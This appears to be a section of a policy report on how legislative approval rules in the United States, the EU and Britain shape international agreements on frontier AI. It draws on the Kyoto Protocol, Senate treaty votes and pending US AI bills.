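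| Who must agree in the United States | Highest share they accept | Possible deals | Likely deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 80% | 40–80% | 60% |
| President and 51 senators | 60% | 40–60% | 50% |
| President and 60 senators | 50% | 40–50% | 45% |
| President and 67 senators | 30% | None | None |

Opposition at home helps this president up to a point, because the president can truthfully tell the other government that the Senate would reject a stricter rule. Thomas Schelling made this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*. But once the limit falls below 40 per cent, the two governments cannot reach an agreement.

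The example also shows why counting vetoes can mislead. If the House of Representatives also had to approve but would accept 70 per cent, its veto would change nothing, because the Senate's limit is already lower. Veto players' preferences matter more than their number or party.

### Three American routes

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present consent. The House has no vote. After the Senate consents, the president can ratify the treaty or decline to, though people often say that the Senate ratifies treaties.

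After approval, a treaty may need a further law before it binds companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law implementing it, so the United States was late in declaring its chemical plants. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need a similar law.

Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary statute, which takes a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. In the Senate, however, opponents can usually filibuster, prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate as a statute in 1993 by 61–38, a margin too small to approve a treaty. Congress had agreed in advance to vote promptly on trade agreements and not to amend them. That arrangement lapsed in 2021, but Congress could create a similar one for AI agreements.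 The statute approving an agreement could also impose the agreement's duties on companies.

The president can make an executive agreement quickly and without congressional approval, and such an agreement is enough for the planned US–China incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. But it cannot override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided, and the president needs existing legal power to carry it out. The Commerce Department's power over exports was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it does not obviously extend to making a developer admit Chinese inspectors.

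The next president can also cancel an executive agreement. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it and Trump left it again.

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, while Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. They have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). No party has won a larger House majority since 1990 (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). In the Senate, the Democratic group has 56 members, including two independents (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That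 Enough?*), and Republicans have the other 44.

The table shows the votes each route takes if every member votes.

| Route | House | Senate | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No vote | 67 | 11 senators |
| Statute with the president's signature | 218 | 60 to end debate, 51 to pass | 4 senators |
| Statute over the president's veto | 290 | 67 | 30 representatives and 11 senators |
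| Executive agreement | No vote | No vote | None |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto. A treaty that Trump negotiated and every Republican senator supported would still need the votes of 23 Democrats.

The power to override a veto is less useful for international agreements than for domestic law. Congress could impose testing rules on American developers over Trump's objection if it had the votes, but it can't negotiate with China or make a president ratify a treaty. Given Trump's opposition to global AI rules, Congress is more likely to restrain American developers by itself before 2029 than to approve a treaty that restrains developers in other countries too.

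The gap between 60 and 67 votes may also be smaller than it looks. Sarah Binder, a specialist on Congress, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to change so much that it would attract a dozen or more, because few senators hold positions between those of the two parties. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought that coalitions large enough to override a veto were no longer inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the president to Congress. Casey Burgat, a former congressional researcher, saw little room for bipartisan legislation.

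Democrats also have to keep their own senators united. They can lose five of them and still win a simple majority vote, but on a treaty they would have to replace each lost vote with a Republican one. If six Democrats rejected an AI treaty as too weak, it would need 17 Republican votes instead of 11.

### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

The US Senate's response to the Kyoto Protocol is the best-known case of a legislature making its country's participation conditional on that of other countries. At a UN conference in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate new emission limits for industrialised countries only. Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it. Many American senators worried that factories and jobs would move to countries without limits, such as China and India.

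On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind the president, but it had far more supporters than the 34 senators needed to block a treaty.

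Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, in November 1998. The protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7 per cent below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. The EU accepted a cut of 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent, while developing countries accepted no limits. Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, saying that key developing countries would first have to take part in a meaningful way. In March 2001 the new president, George W. Bush, rejected it, objecting, much as the Byrd–Hagel resolution had, that it exempted China and India and would harm the economy.

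The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly kept it from taking effect. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17 per cent, so without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so late in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

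Clinton was a Democrat and the Senate was Republican, but every Democratic senator who voted supported the resolution, so a Democratic Senate would probably have blocked the protocol too. A legislature united against an agreement can be a harder obstacle than a divided one, because the president has no likely supporters to win over.

The case only partly supports the argument for conditional adoption. The resolution made other countries' commitments a condition, but not their compliance. Its second condition would also have given senators a reason to refuse even if China had accepted limits. Senators from coal states may have found China's absence a more respectable objection than the cost to their own industries. Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, so its supporters probably had different motives.

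The EU, Japan and Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to, which suggests that states do not always wait for their largest competitor. Canada ratified it too, but announced in 2011 that it would leave and complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China.

A senator could easily write a similar resolution on AI, demanding, as in 1997, that any agreement also bind China. A US–China limit on frontier AI would meet that demand from the start, but an agreement between the United States and its allies that left China unrestricted would not.

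### The AI bills in Congress

The Senate has no AI treaty to consider, but the bills in Congress affect what the United States could promise other countries. A government can more easily commit to something its own law already requires.

The main safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Two more members from each party joined them, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sorts their developers by size:

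- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also face assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department had licensed.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

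Some of the bill's less noticed clauses could help with international coordination. Developers would have to explain how their plans use "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", so guidance from the international evaluation network could gain some force in American law without a treaty. The Commerce Department could also set the format of companies' reports, which would let it adopt a shared format for incident reports if governments agreed on one.

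Another clause is less helpful because it lets the department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in two years developers could match today's 10²⁶ models with about a ninth of the computing, and new models of that strength could fall outside the law.

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the bill, showed no action beyond referral to two committees. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one in January.

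Senators were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed giving developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. They also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had by then raised concerns in public. Democrats take control of that committee in January.

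Anthropic circulated a third proposal, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk on roughly the scale used in the FRONTIER Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the models but would not need a licence.

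In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that evaluators without licensing standards would compete to offer the easiest checks, and that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced its models offline in June. But narrow grounds for blocking a model would also make an international limit hard to enforce. If the United States agreed with China to hold back a type of model, officials would have to prove that each model of that type posed an imminent risk, unless Congress changed the law again.

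The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

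Both parties are split over these proposals. Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed an earlier, broader version within hours of its release by Obernolte and Trahan in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a group of progressive Democrats, led by Sanders, who challenge the party's centrists over data centres and AI companies' political money. Sanders also wants to work with China on AI safety. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, although three Republicans were proposing some. It could therefore be easier to find four Republican senators who support an AI bill than 56 Democratic ones.

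### The dispute over state laws

Much of the dispute has been about preemption, or whether a federal law should override the states' AI laws. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The White House later issued an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website.

The June draft from Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. The sponsors then narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal law would address. Trahan's office says this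 change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group.

Hashim says even the narrower version would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

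Supporters of preemption say developers need one set of rules instead of fifty. Opponents reply that Congress could replace working state laws with a weak federal one and then fail to update it for years.

A single federal standard would make it easier for the United States to adopt a shared international test or reporting format for the whole country. But California already requires developers to disclose evidence about their safety practices. If a federal law ended that requirement without a comparable replacement, American officials would have less information to share with other governments. The strength of the federal rules therefore matters more for international commitments than whether they override state rules.

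### Approval in the EU and Britain

The EU divides the negotiation and approval of international agreements among three institutions. The Council, where member governments sit, authorises talks. The European Commission usually conducts them, and the Council then signs and concludes the agreement. Most major agreements need the European Parliament's consent, including those on subjects where it shares the power to legislate. In 2012 Parliament rejected an international agreement on counterfeiting by 478 votes to 39.

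The Council of the EU usually decides by a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A single government therefore cannot normally block an agreement, though some subjects require unanimity. The EU used this general procedure to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026.

Approval becomes much harder if an EU agreement also covers powers that member states have kept. Each state then has to ratify it under its own rules, and some have to consult regional parliaments. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of a trade agreement between the EU and Canada. An agreement on testing commercial AI models could probably stay within the EU's powers, but one on military AI would involve national security, which the EU's treaties leave to the member states.

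In Britain the government negotiates and ratifies treaties. Under a 2010 law it must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but neither chamber has to hold a vote. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly objecting. The House of Lords can only make the government explain why it still wants to ratify. A government with a majority in the Commons can therefore be fairly sure of ratifying what it signs.

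Treaties do not change British domestic law by themselves, so Parliament has to legislate if a treaty gives AI developers new duties. Even in a parliamentary system, a government can fail to get an international agreement approved, as Theresa May's did in 2019. Parliament had passed a special law that required its approval of the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the governing party was split.

### Does division obstruct agreements?

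A few prominent Senate votes give a mixed answer.

| Agreement | President | Senate majority | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Republican | Democratic | 83–0 | Approved |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Republican | Democratic | 93–5 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Democratic | Republican | 74–26 | Approved |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1999 | Democratic | Republican | 48–51 | Rejected |
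| New START, 2010 | Democratic | Democratic | 71–26 | Approved |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | Democratic | Democratic | 61–38 | Rejected |

In the table, opposition-controlled Senates approved three of the four treaties they voted on, while Senates controlled by the president's party approved only one of two. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish an approval rate, and presidents often avoid votes they expect to lose, as Clinton did with Kyoto. Still, the table shows that an opposition Senate does not always block treaties.

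In their 1997 model of trade negotiations, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff call a government divided when its executive and legislature want different things, whichever parties they belong to. They found that deeper division makes agreements less likely and reduces how much those agreements open up trade. Schelling's bargaining advantage appears only under limited conditions, and a legislature whose preferences differ greatly from the executive's is more likely to prevent a deal than to improve it. An election between signing and approval adds uncertainty, so negotiators may sign an agreement that legislators then reject.

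Evidence from actual negotiations also counts against Schelling's argument. In *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book of case studies co-edited by Putnam, Peter Evans concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and seldom gained much when they did. Kyoto fits this conclusion. American negotiators arrived with a 95–0 vote behind them, about as credible a constraint as a legislature can provide, but developing countries still refused to accept limits.

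Domestic constraints can change an agreement's form. When governments negotiated the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they left countries' emission targets legally non-binding, partly so that President Obama could join without Senate approval. This allowed the United States to join, but it weakened every country's commitments.

Research suggests that treaties can stall for reasons other than party conflict. Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson (2013) found that states took longer to ratify investment treaties they had signed when the executive faced more constraints at home. Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse (2015) argued that American treaties also stall because approval takes up Senate time and political capital that leaders would rather use for something else. An AI treaty could stall for this reason even if nobody strongly opposed it. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds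 us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Political division obstructs international agreements most when the branches of government disagree about the subject and a supermajority rule lets a minority block approval. Both US parties are divided internally on AI, so a change in party control is a poor guide to what Congress would approve.

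### How doubts about approval affect other governments

Putnam distinguished between a government deliberately breaking a promise and being unable to get it approved at home. Both harm other governments. They often can't tell which has happened, because a leader who benefits from the failure can blame the legislature for it.

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a chance *q* that the United States will approve an agreement and a chance *k* that it will keep the agreement once approved. If the government has to start complying before the American vote, it must rely on the chance that both will happen, which is *q* × *k*. If it is 90 per cent confident that the United States would keep the agreement but only 70 per cent confident that the Senate would approve it, that chance is 63 per cent. This is just below the two-thirds threshold in the original two-state example, so the government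 does not comply, although it mostly trusts the United States to keep the agreement. To comply, it would need to put the chance of approval above 74 per cent.

A treaty that binds neither side until both ratify it solves part of this problem. The foreign government can wait for the Senate's vote, after which only *k* matters. But developers on both sides could build stronger models during the wait. The Senate approved New START more than eight months after Obama signed it, which is longer than Finke's estimate of the American lead in AI.

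An executive agreement avoids the wait for legislative approval, but leaves doubt about whether it will survive the next election. In March 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran made the deal anyway, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A government that remembers this case will set *k* lower for any agreement that rests only on a president's signature.

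An agreement that is hard to approve can be more credible once it is approved. A treaty that has won the votes of 67 US senators, many from the opposition, probably has enough support to survive a change of president. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that agreements the United States made as treaties tended to last longer than those it made as executive agreements. Presidents may choose treaties for agreements that would have lasted anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

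China has the reverse problem. The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves important treaties, so other governments have little reason to doubt approval. For the same reason, they learn little from a Chinese ratification about whether the leadership will keep its word.

Senate approval of a treaty does not guarantee that the United States will stay in it. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of senators or a new act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, which would reassure other members but might make a president less willing to join.

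A president can also improve the chance of approval by involving senators before there is a text to vote on. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group to observe arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Its members followed the negotiations that produced the INF Treaty, so they could raise objections while negotiators could still address them. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions and Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably did more to win the treaty's 93 Senate votes. But inviting observers takes little effort, and a president who needs at least 23 Democrats to approve a treaty would have good reason to do it.
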